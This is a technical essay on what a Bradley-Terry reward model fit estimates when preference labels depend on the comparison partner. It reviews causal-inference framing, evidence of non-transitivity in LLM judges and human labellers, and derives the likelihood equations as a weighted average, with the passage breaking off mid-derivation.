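# What a Bradley-Terry reward fit estimates when labels depend on the comparison partner

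## The Bradley-Terry reward fit and what it assumes about comparison partners

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal answer or grade one on a consistent scale. The developers collect these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the language model or to choose among its outputs. The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against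 the reward model.

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into numbers. Ernst Zermelo wrote it down in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). It gives each player, or each response, a single score. This is fairly natural for chess players, but for responses to a prompt it carries an easily missed assumption about the other response in the comparison.

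### From labelled pairs to scores

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the labeller preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses from 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, was "Jacob Zuma". The labeller preferred GPT-4's response, which gave Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of the model's last update and recommended checking a recent source.

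The *comparison partner* of a response is the other response that the labeller sees beside it. Here, GPT-4's cautious answer had a weak partner, an out-of-date name. The same answer might have lost to a bare and correct "Cyril Ramaphosa". A response's partners depend on how the developer builds the pairs. Developers most commonly sample several responses from one base model and have a person, a reward model or a language model judge pick out preferred and dispreferred ones, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). Some developers instead pair responses from models of different ability.

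For a prompt x and responses y and y', the Bradley-Terry model sets

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The inverse of the sigmoid is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 1. So under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y beats y' is r(x, y) − r(x, y').

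To fit the model, developers choose the scores that make the observed labels most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood, the sum over all records of

log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Each record therefore adds a penalty of −log σ(gap). The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. This is logistic regression on differences of scores. In practice r is a neural network. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a head that returns one number. The network can score responses that nobody has labelled. It has to, because a typical response appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The simpler case is a single prompt with a few responses i, j and k, each with its own free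 score r(i), and many labels for the pairs.

The labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change any predicted probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities and the same optimum in the reinforcement learning step. Scores therefore cannot be compared across prompts, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

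### What developers do with the scores

In the reinforcement learning step, the developer adjusts the language model's *policy*, meaning the distribution from which it draws responses, so as to maximise

average r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy, reference policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference, usually the model before this step, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In each round of proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for the job, the current model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy a little towards the high-scoring ones.

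*On-policy* samples are responses generated by the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) extends the term to preference pairs from a recent checkpoint of that model. The pairs used to fit a reward model are often on-policy when training starts but stop being on-policy as the model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit the reward model to samples from the starting policy, then apply it to a policy that drifts increasingly far from that starting point.

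Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. (Best-of-N pair construction also draws N candidates, but it pairs the best with a rejected one to make a training record.) Selection uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choice. This is the central point in Sun and colleagues' argument that Bradley-Terry is not a necessary choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores, because it balances reward against the KL penalty.

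### A comparison as a treatment

The potential outcomes framework from causal inference helps clarify what a label measures. In this framework, a patient in a drug trial has one outcome that would follow if they took the drug and another that would follow if they did not. The effect of the drug is the contrast between the two. Investigators see only one of these outcomes for any patient. Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* that they therefore cannot in general observe an individual effect, though they can estimate an average one under certain assumptions.

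Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, carry this over to preference data. Their treatment is the whole triple of prompt and two responses. Each labeller has a potential label L(x; y, y') for every triple they might have seen, equal to 1 if they would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y', and the dataset records the label only for the triple they did see. Three assumptions then make the average potential label equal to the observed frequency of preferring y:

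- Consistency: the recorded label is the potential label for the triple that the labeller saw.
- Unconfoundedness: which triple a labeller gets has nothing to do with how that labeller would judge it. This fails if, say, medical experts write their own technical prompts and also favour technical answers.
- Positivity: every triple has some chance of turning up. No dataset of free text comes close to this, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition on underlying features of the texts.

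None of the three limits how a label may depend on the partner. L(x; y, y') and L(x; y, y'') are separate quantities, and nothing so far relates them. In an appendix, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the relevant experiment, which holds the prompt and the first response fixed, swaps the second response, and measures how the expected preference changes. They do not pursue it because the number of possible contrasts is enormous.

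The restriction enters in their next step, which connects potential labels to Bradley-Terry. They give each response a *potential reward*, R(x, y) for the first and R'(x, y') for the second, and set the expected label to σ(R(x, y) − R'(x, y')). The reward for y no longer depends on y'. A footnote allows R and R' to differ, for instance when labellers tend to overvalue whichever response is on the left. This relaxes the model but still does not let the reward for y depend on y', since a fixed bonus for the left-hand response is the same whatever response is on the right.

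Sun and colleagues reach the same result with a model of annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the Bradley-Terry formula follows. The model assumes that annotators value each response separately and then compare only the totals. It doesn't describe an annotator who notices an error in one response only because the other gets the fact right. There are also options between a separate potential label for every pair and a single reward per response. One is an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts full treatment assignments into the few conditions that an analyst expects to matter.

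### The restriction as an equation

Fix a prompt and average over which response appears on the left. Write p(i,j) for the probability that a labeller prefers response i when its partner is j, and m(i,j) for the log-odds of that probability. The *partner-specific effect* of i over j is the advantage of i when both face the same partner k:

m(i,k) − m(j,k).

By convention m(j,j) = 0, as if a response facing a copy of itself won half the time. Setting k = j then gives m(i,j), the direct comparison. The Bradley-Terry restriction is that

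m(i,k) − m(j,k) is the same for every partner k.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, then m(i,k) = r(i) − r(k) and m(j,k) = r(j) − r(k). The effect of i over j with partner k is the difference between these, r(i) − r(j), which doesn't depend on k. Conversely, suppose that the effect is the same for every partner. Let 0 be any reference response, and define r(i) = m(i,0). The effect of i over j is r(i) − r(j) with partner 0 and m(i,j) with partner j. These must be equal, so m(i,j) = r(i) − r(j), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The model is therefore equivalent to the assumption that the effect is the same for every partner.

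I. J. Good proposed an equivalent condition in 1955, which Hamilton and colleagues call transitivity of odds. It requires the odds of i against j, times the odds of j against k, to equal the odds of i against k. This is restrictive because ten responses form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own log-odds, while ten scores supply only nine free differences. Once nine log-odds set those differences, the other 36 are determined.

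*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly if a developer draws the winner of each pair from one distribution and the loser independently from another. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Labels made this way record which distribution a response came from. If a person instead reads both responses and chooses one, the preferences may not fit Bradley-Terry.

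### Win probabilities and log-odds

Win rates are not a reliable test for partner dependence. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly for three responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0. The table compares how A and B do against each possible partner.

| Partner k | p(A,k) | p(B,k) | Difference in probability | m(A,k) | m(B,k) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
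| B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A wins 73% of the time against B and 88% against C, so its win probability depends on its partner. Its lead over B in win probability also depends on the partner, and is 23 percentage points against B and 15 against C. Against a very poor partner with a score of −3, both responses would nearly always win, and the lead would shrink to about one point. These changes are consistent with the model because the difference between A's and B's log-odds of winning is 1 against each partner.

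Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group than in another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whether an effect varies with a third variable depends on the scale used to measure it. For a Bradley-Terry fit, the relevant scale is log-odds, and *partner dependence* means that m(i,k) − m(j,k) varies with k.

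The choice of scale is partly a convention. If the annotators' biases followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be a rival model, the Thurstone model. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C on that model's scale, the log-odds advantage of A over B would be 1.67 when they are compared directly and 2.09 when each is compared with C. This counts as partner dependence, even though each annotator still values every response on its own. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, so small departures like this probably matter little.

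If m(A,B) and m(B,C) stay at 1 but A beats C 95% of the time, m(A,C) is 3 rather than 2. This could happen if C contains a mistake that only A's explanation exposes. A's advantage over B is then 1 when they meet directly and 2 when both are compared with C. The pairwise majorities still agree on the order A, B, C, without a cycle. But no three scores can reproduce all three probabilities, because score gaps of 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C force a gap of 2 between A and C.

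The fit still returns three scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores give the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. A related theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the responses come from. Two developers with the same prompt, responses and labellers could therefore get different scores just by pairing the responses differently. Either developer may then use those scores to choose among strong on-policy samples, which are most naturally compared with one another rather than with the responses in the training pairs.

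When the advantage of one response over another varies with the comparison partner, the fitted score converges, with unlimited data, to an average of partner-specific effects. The questions are which average this is, what sets its weights, and whether the score still picks the right response once the partners change.

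## Labels that depend on the partner, and how often they occur

Partner dependence varies in degree. Each partner might change the advantage of one response over another in its own way, or only a rough feature of the partner, such as its length, might matter. Statisticians developed a vocabulary for these differences for experiments on people who influence one another, and it applies to preference labels with little change.

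### The partner as part of a response's exposure

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, analyse an experiment on a programme meant to reduce conflict among middle school students. The experimenters chose students at random to take part. A student's behaviour could depend on their own participation, their friends' participation, or in principle the whole list of participants. With N students there are 2^N possible lists, too many to treat each as a separate condition. An exposure mapping is a function f(z, θ) that takes the full list, or assignment, z and the student's own traits θ, here their friendships, and returns one of a few exposures, such as "did not take part but has a friend who did". The mapping is *properly specified* if any two assignments that give a student the same exposure would give that student the same outcome.

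In a preference dataset, the response corresponds to the student, and its partner to everyone else's treatment. We use the partner-specific effect, m(i,k) − m(j,k), as the outcome because win probabilities vary with the partner even under Bradley-Terry. A mapping g that sorts partners into classes is properly specified if, for every i and j, the partner-specific effect is the same for all partners k in a class.

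If g puts all partners into a single class, the Bradley-Terry model follows. If it puts each partner in its own class, labels collected with one partner provide no information about labels with another. Aronow and Samii point out that with completely arbitrary dependence there is no meaningful way to estimate the average effect of a particular exposure, so an analyst has to use judgement to choose a grouping between these extremes. Two natural ways to group partners are by whether they are weak or strong, and by whether they are longer or shorter than the response they are compared with.

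If one pool supplies both the responses under study and their partners, the weak-or-strong split is at best an approximation unless Bradley-Terry holds. Take a weak response i and a strong response j. With j as the partner, the effect of i over j is m(i,j) − m(j,j), which is m(i,j). With i as the partner, it is m(i,i) − m(j,i), which is also m(i,j). Since j is strong and i is weak, the effect of i over j is the same for both classes of partner. The effect of one weak response over another is the difference between their effects over the same strong response, so it cannot vary with the partner either. The same reasoning applies to two strong responses. A developer could avoid this restriction by drawing the partners from a separate reference set, such as the outputs of an older model.

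A bias towards length may or may not fit Bradley-Terry, depending on its form. Suppose that labellers judge by quality but add a fixed bonus c to the log-odds of whichever response is longer, and that A is longer than B, which is longer than C. A gets the bonus when compared directly with B, but if A and B are each compared with C, both get it and it cancels. A's advantage over B in log-odds is therefore larger by c in the direct comparison than in the comparison through C. If the bonus were instead proportional to the difference in length, the labels would not depend on the partner in this way, because each response's score could include a term proportional to its own length.

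Most exposure mappings an analyst could write down will miss something that affects the outcome. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, observes that analysts usually use a mapping both to pick out the aspect of the treatment they care about and to assume that nothing else about the treatment affects the outcome. The analyst can do the first without assuming the second. For each exposure, Sävje averages a unit's outcome over all the assignments that produce that exposure, weighted by their probabilities in the experiment, and defines the effect as the difference between two such averages. This difference equals the ordinary exposure effect if the mapping is properly specified, and it is still well defined if the mapping is not.

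This could be a response's average win probability against weak partners, weighted by how often the design produces each one. The average is defined however much the weak partners differ, but it depends on the design. If one developer's weak partners are mostly off-topic and another's mostly contain factual errors, the two developers will estimate different quantities under the same name.

Sävje also proves that standard estimators converge on the average effect even when the mapping is badly wrong, provided that its errors are only weakly related across units. A developer can therefore expect the errors to average out when drawing a new weak partner for each comparison, but not when using one weak partner throughout, because every comparison then shares that partner's peculiarities.

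### How a partner changes the verdict

The most obvious mechanism is that a partner can make an error easier to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by supposing that labellers have limited attention. Let R(i) be the value that a labeller would give response i after full consideration. The log-odds of preferring i to j are then

m(i,j) = η(i,j) + β(i,j) × (R(i) − R(j)),

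where β measures how much of the real difference gets through to the label, and η is a default lean, for example towards a familiar format. A pair can split the labellers evenly because the responses really are about equally good, or because a large difference is hard to see. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, Bradley-Terry still holds, with all the scores shrunk or stretched by β. If β varies between pairs, it generally fails.

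Suppose a prompt asks for a proof. Response C is fluent but has one wrong step. Response B follows the same route and gets that step right, so a labeller comparing the two can see the error. Response A is a better proof than B but takes a different route, so the wrong step in C is easy to miss when C is compared with A. Xing gives a numerical example with this structure. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so A wins 60% of the time against either of the others, while B beats C 88% of the time. The better response wins most of the time in every pair. But the effect of A over B is 0.4 when they are compared directly and 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6 when each is compared with C. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B above A.

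There is some evidence that people's choices also depend on the comparison partner outside language models. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two hypothetical candidates described by attributes such as age, gender and experience. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) models a candidate's value as a weighted sum of attributes, with weights that shift according to what stands out in each choice. The same candidate's value can therefore change with the opponent. The theory predicts, among other things, that an attribute's measured effect shrinks or even reverses as researchers add more attributes to the profiles. Both existing data and the paper's preregistered experiments supported the predictions. However, political profiles differ greatly from model responses, and the experiments varied the attributes shown instead of tracking one profile across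 many opponents.

Labellers may also judge different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds data of this kind from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, rated on four dimensions. For each example it selects three responses such that A beats B on one dimension, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, then labels each pair by the dimension on which it was chosen. The data show that ordinary responses have the mix of strengths and weaknesses that a cycle needs. Because the cycles are constructed, they can't be used to estimate how often real labellers switch criteria from pair to pair.

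Partner dependence can arise even when every labeller is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the Condorcet paradox to make this point. Suppose one labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When their labels are pooled, the log-odds advantage of A over B is 0.69 if the two are compared directly and −1.39 if it is calculated from their comparisons with C. Less balanced disagreements can distort the log-odds even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. Preference datasets routinely pool labellers, and pooling also affects the fitted scores, so this is perhaps the hardest mechanism to avoid.

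### Noise, position bias and cycles

In principle, sampling noise is easy to tell apart from partner dependence. If a hundred labellers judge a pair, the share who prefer i will differ a little from p(i,j), and the difference shrinks with more labels. Partner dependence is a property of the probabilities themselves, so it remains even with unlimited data.

Careless labelling at a constant rate creates partner dependence on the log-odds scale, although it never changes which of two responses is more likely to win. Suppose labellers toss a coin half the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. The log-odds are then 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C, because the coin tosses stop any response from winning more than 75% of the time. A's advantage over B is therefore 0.80 when the two are compared directly, but 0.25 when each is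 compared with C.

Position bias can also create partner dependence. A fixed bonus for the first response causes none while the order stays fixed, but averaging over both orders only roughly cancels the bonus. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first position adds 2 to the log-odds. In the averaged labels, A's log-odds advantage over B is 0.45 when the two are compared directly and 0.60 when it is calculated from their comparisons with C. A study that holds the order fixed therefore gives cleaner evidence of partner dependence than one that only balances the order.

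A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is an extreme form of partner dependence. Violations of *strong stochastic transitivity* are a broader form. This condition requires that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. Whenever it fails, comparing two of the responses with the third reverses the order given by their direct comparison. If i beats k less often than j does, comparing i and j with k puts j ahead, even though i usually beats j. If i beats k less often than it beats j, comparing j and k with i puts k ahead, even though j usually beats k.

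Xing's proof example violates strong stochastic transitivity without a cycle. Bradley-Terry can also fail when strong stochastic transitivity holds, as in the earlier case where only A's explanation exposes a mistake in C. Counting cycles therefore misses most forms of partner dependence, and testing for strong stochastic transitivity misses cases where the partner changes only the size of an advantage. Most of the available evidence comes from these two kinds of study.

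### Language models as judges

For training pairs labeled by a language model, the closest evidence comes from studies in which a language model judges several responses to the same prompt.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the outputs of 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. Each judge saw every pair of outputs in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They then picked four triples of models, with large or small gaps in performance, and counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were non-transitive.

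| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third model | Non-transitive, GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If a judge chose at random between the two options in each pair, with no ties, 25% of triples would be cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo is close to that rate. GPT-4-Turbo has a much lower rate, but it doubles when all three models being compared are close in quality. This matters for a reward model that must choose among strong samples from one policy, since those samples also tend to be close in quality.

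Xu and colleagues also measured something closer to partner dependence. For each pair of outputs in a triple, they predicted the pair's win probability under Bradley-Terry from the judge's preferences between each member and the third output. For A and B, the prediction is σ(m(A,C) − m(B,C)), which converts the partner-specific effect with C as the partner into a probability. They measured the divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when Bradley-Terry holds. The divergence averaged 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was again highest when the three models were similar.

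Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one pair on which the preference flipped when the order of the responses changed. Such instructions produced far more non-transitive triples. But some of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive triples involved no flips, so its preferences also depended on the partner for other reasons. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity.

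When the researchers averaged over all instructions to get a win rate for each pair of models, the cycles disappeared, but smaller departures from Bradley-Terry remained. GPT-4-Turbo, here as a contestant, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

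AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, so every model has the same partner. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on the position of 61% of the models on average. This is weaker evidence of partner dependence than the results for single instructions, because models of nearly equal strength can swap ranks by chance, and win rates averaged over instructions can violate Bradley-Terry even if it holds for each instruction.

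These judges are old. The GPT-4-Turbo version dates from November 2023, and by late 2026 developers have far better models. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three somewhat newer models as judges of long answers to questions. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. Each verdict was the majority of three runs at temperature zero, so random variation between runs should account for few of these violations.

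The percentages are not comparable with those for AlpacaEval because Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The third verdict then either completes the order or violates it by closing a cycle. Random verdicts would close a cycle in half of these triples. All three judges agreed with human preferences about equally often, 68 to 69% of the time, but the highest violation rate was over three times the lowest. Accuracy on single pairs is evidently a poor guide to whether a judge's labels fit one score per response. The dataset holds 1.3 million human preferences, but the violation rates describe only the AI judges.

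The broadest test came in September 2026. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between items in four sets of 50: jokes, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt, with repeated samples. The researchers measured how far the win probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall that sampling noise alone would produce if each item had a single underlying score. This test allows win probability to be any increasing function of the score gap, so the result does not depend on the log-odds scale.

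When the researchers held the wording and order fixed, every test still rejected the single-score explanation at the 5% level, and most gave the smallest p-value the procedure could produce. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

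The size of the excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, win probabilities fell short by an average of 0.02 percentage points more than noise would explain. For OLMo 3 7B on the dilemmas, the figure was 9 points. On jokes, perhaps the closest of the four to judging response quality, it was about 1 point for Gemma 4 31B and nearly 6 for OLMo 3 7B. These sizes are more informative than the p-values, because even a trivial departure becomes statistically significant with enough samples.

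Chawla and colleagues think that each language model mixes several internally consistent orderings, much like a pool of labellers. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one in most cases. For example, Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, was third in two of the orderings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and forty-first in the dominant one. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, against 5.7% overall. None of the items was a response to a prompt, so the study only suggests that the same thing happens in reward-model data, but it does weaken the case that newer models no longer have the problem.

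### Human labellers

Most of the human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between responses from two anonymous models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an early release of the votes, but the remaining win rates did not fit a total ordering. However, observed win rates can violate an ordering by chance, particularly when models are close in strength.

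Xing tested whether chance alone could explain the departures from Bradley-Terry in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. He split the observed log-odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a remainder that no scores can. If Bradley-Terry held exactly, the remainder would be only noise. It made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulated datasets with the same number of votes per pair and no partner dependence (p = 0.008). Only 5% of the simulations exceeded 3.5%. The excess was still significant when he changed the minimum number of votes per pair, and it was largest for coding prompts, where errors may be harder to spot.

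One score per model does not fully describe this real human preference data. The misfit is small, about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise, when a single vote can carry up to one bit. But the items compared are models, so each win rate averages over many prompts and voters. That averaging could have produced the misfit even if each voter followed Bradley-Terry on each prompt. It could also have hidden larger effects on single prompts, as it did with the cycles in AlpacaEval. Xing says the result does not establish limited attention as the cause.

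The evidence that pooled labellers differ in what they value is clearer. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas. In the largest component, with 59% of the weight, answers favour protecting children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favour protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. The remaining 15% follows neither pattern. These components are inferred from a statistical model and have not been independently confirmed, but such a split would be enough to make the pooled labels depend on the comparison partner.

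Any such measurement must account for how often people change their minds about the same pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few people and pairs, the overall figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

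Even so, it gives a rough noise floor. Suppose that Bradley-Terry holds exactly for three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Two independent judgements of the same pair would agree 67% of the time on average, close to the measured rate. If a labeller judged each of the three pairs once, the labels would form a cycle about 13% of the time, even with no partner dependence. A cycle rate of 10% in single human labels would therefore not show partner dependence. The same rate would be stronger evidence of it for an AI judge at temperature zero, because such a judge mostly repeats its verdicts.

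Repeated ratings of single responses are no more stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same person had scored near-identical items, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If the person saw other responses alongside it each time, those may explain some of the change, but a reader cannot distinguish their effect from a shift in mood or attention using the scores alone.

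A direct test would have people judge the same two responses against several different partners, with enough repeats to distinguish the partner's effect from noise. None of the human studies here does this. The Arena votes come closest, but they compare models instead of responses. Existing datasets are little help because most responses in them have only one partner. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice.

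## What the maximum-likelihood equations average

Suppose that labellers judge two responses to a prompt, A and B, by comparing each with two partners, a weak response W and a strong response S. They never compare A with B directly, or W with S. A might be a well-presented answer with a mistake that is hard to see beside W and easy to see beside S. With unlimited labels, the win probabilities and log-odds are:

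| Partner k | p(A,k) | p(B,k) | m(A,k) | m(B,k) | Effect of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.39 | +0.81 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.85 | −0.20 | −0.65 |

If Bradley-Terry held, the two numbers in the last column would be equal. They have opposite signs, but a Bradley-Terry fit must still return a single gap, r(A) − r(B). With the same responses, labellers and win probabilities, that gap depends on the share of comparisons that involve W. If the share is 80%, the gap is +0.34 and A ranks above B. If it is 20%, the gap is −0.47 and B ranks above A. The order flips at exactly 60%.

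The example contains no cycle, because S usually beats both A and B, and both usually beat W. Comparing A and B directly could not create a cycle, whichever usually won, provided that S usually beats W. But either result would violate strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beat B, S should beat B at least as often as it beats A (70%), but it beats B only 55% of the time. If B usually beat A, B should beat W at least as often as A does (90%), but it beats W only 80% of the time.

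### The equation for each score

Let q(i,j) be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. If A and B have equal numbers of comparisons, and 80% of each one's comparisons are with the weak partner W, then q(A,W) and q(B,W) are 0.40 each, and q(A,S) and q(B,S) are 0.10 each.

Write d for the fitted gap r(i) − r(j). With unlimited data, a fraction p(i,j) of the labels for this pair favour i, so the pair's average log-likelihood is

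p(i,j) log σ(d) + (1 − p(i,j)) log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). Raising r(i) slightly therefore changes the pair's log-likelihood at the rate

p(i,j) (1 − σ(d)) − (1 − p(i,j)) σ(d) = p(i,j) − σ(d).

This is the observed win probability minus the fitted one. At the maximum, no small change to any score can improve the total, so for every response i,

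sum over j of q(i,j) [p(i,j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] = 0.

These are the likelihood equations, one for each response. They require the fitted model to reproduce each response's overall win rate, but not its win rate against any particular partner. In the example with 80% weak partners, A wins 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78% of its comparisons. The fit must match that overall rate, but it can predict too few wins against W and too many against S, as long as the two errors cancel.

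The Elo system for rating chess players leads to the same equations. After each game, it moves both players' ratings by an amount proportional to the result (1 or 0) minus the predicted win probability. The ratings settle around the point where the expected change is zero for every player, which is the condition above. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that this point is unique, up to a constant, if a chain of comparisons links every player to every other, and that the point depends on who plays whom whenever the log-odds are not differences of scores.

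With a limited number of labels, the equations may have no finite solution. A response that wins all of its comparisons has an observed win rate of 100%, which no finite score can reproduce, so its fitted score goes to infinity. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite and unique fit exists exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and later results. A common remedy is to add a prior that pulls scores towards the middle. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) recommends a prior under which all probabilities of beating an average response are equally likely. This prior changes the likelihood in the same way as adding a comparison partner, an imaginary response of average strength that every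 response beats once and loses to once.

### From the equations to a weighted average

The likelihood equations compare probabilities, while partner-specific effects are differences in log-odds. The link between the two is the slope

w(i,j) = [p(i,j) − σ(d)] / [m(i,j) − d], with d = r(i) − r(j).

Since p(i,j) = σ(m(i,j)), the numerator is the vertical difference between two points on the sigmoid curve and the denominator is the horizontal difference. So w(i,j) is the slope of the straight line that joins them. If the fit is exactly right about a pair, the two points coincide and w(i,j) is the slope of the curve at that point, p(i,j) (1 − p(i,j)). The sigmoid rises everywhere and is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 0.25, so every w(i,j) lies between 0 and 0.25. Swapping the two responses does not change w(i,j).

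By this definition, p(i,j) − σ(d) equals w(i,j) [m(i,j) − d]. Substituting this into the likelihood equation for i gives

sum over j of q(i,j) w(i,j) [m(i,j) + r(j) − r(i)] = 0,

and solving for r(i) gives

r(i) = sum over j of q(i,j) w(i,j) [m(i,j) + r(j)] / sum over j of q(i,j) w(i,j).

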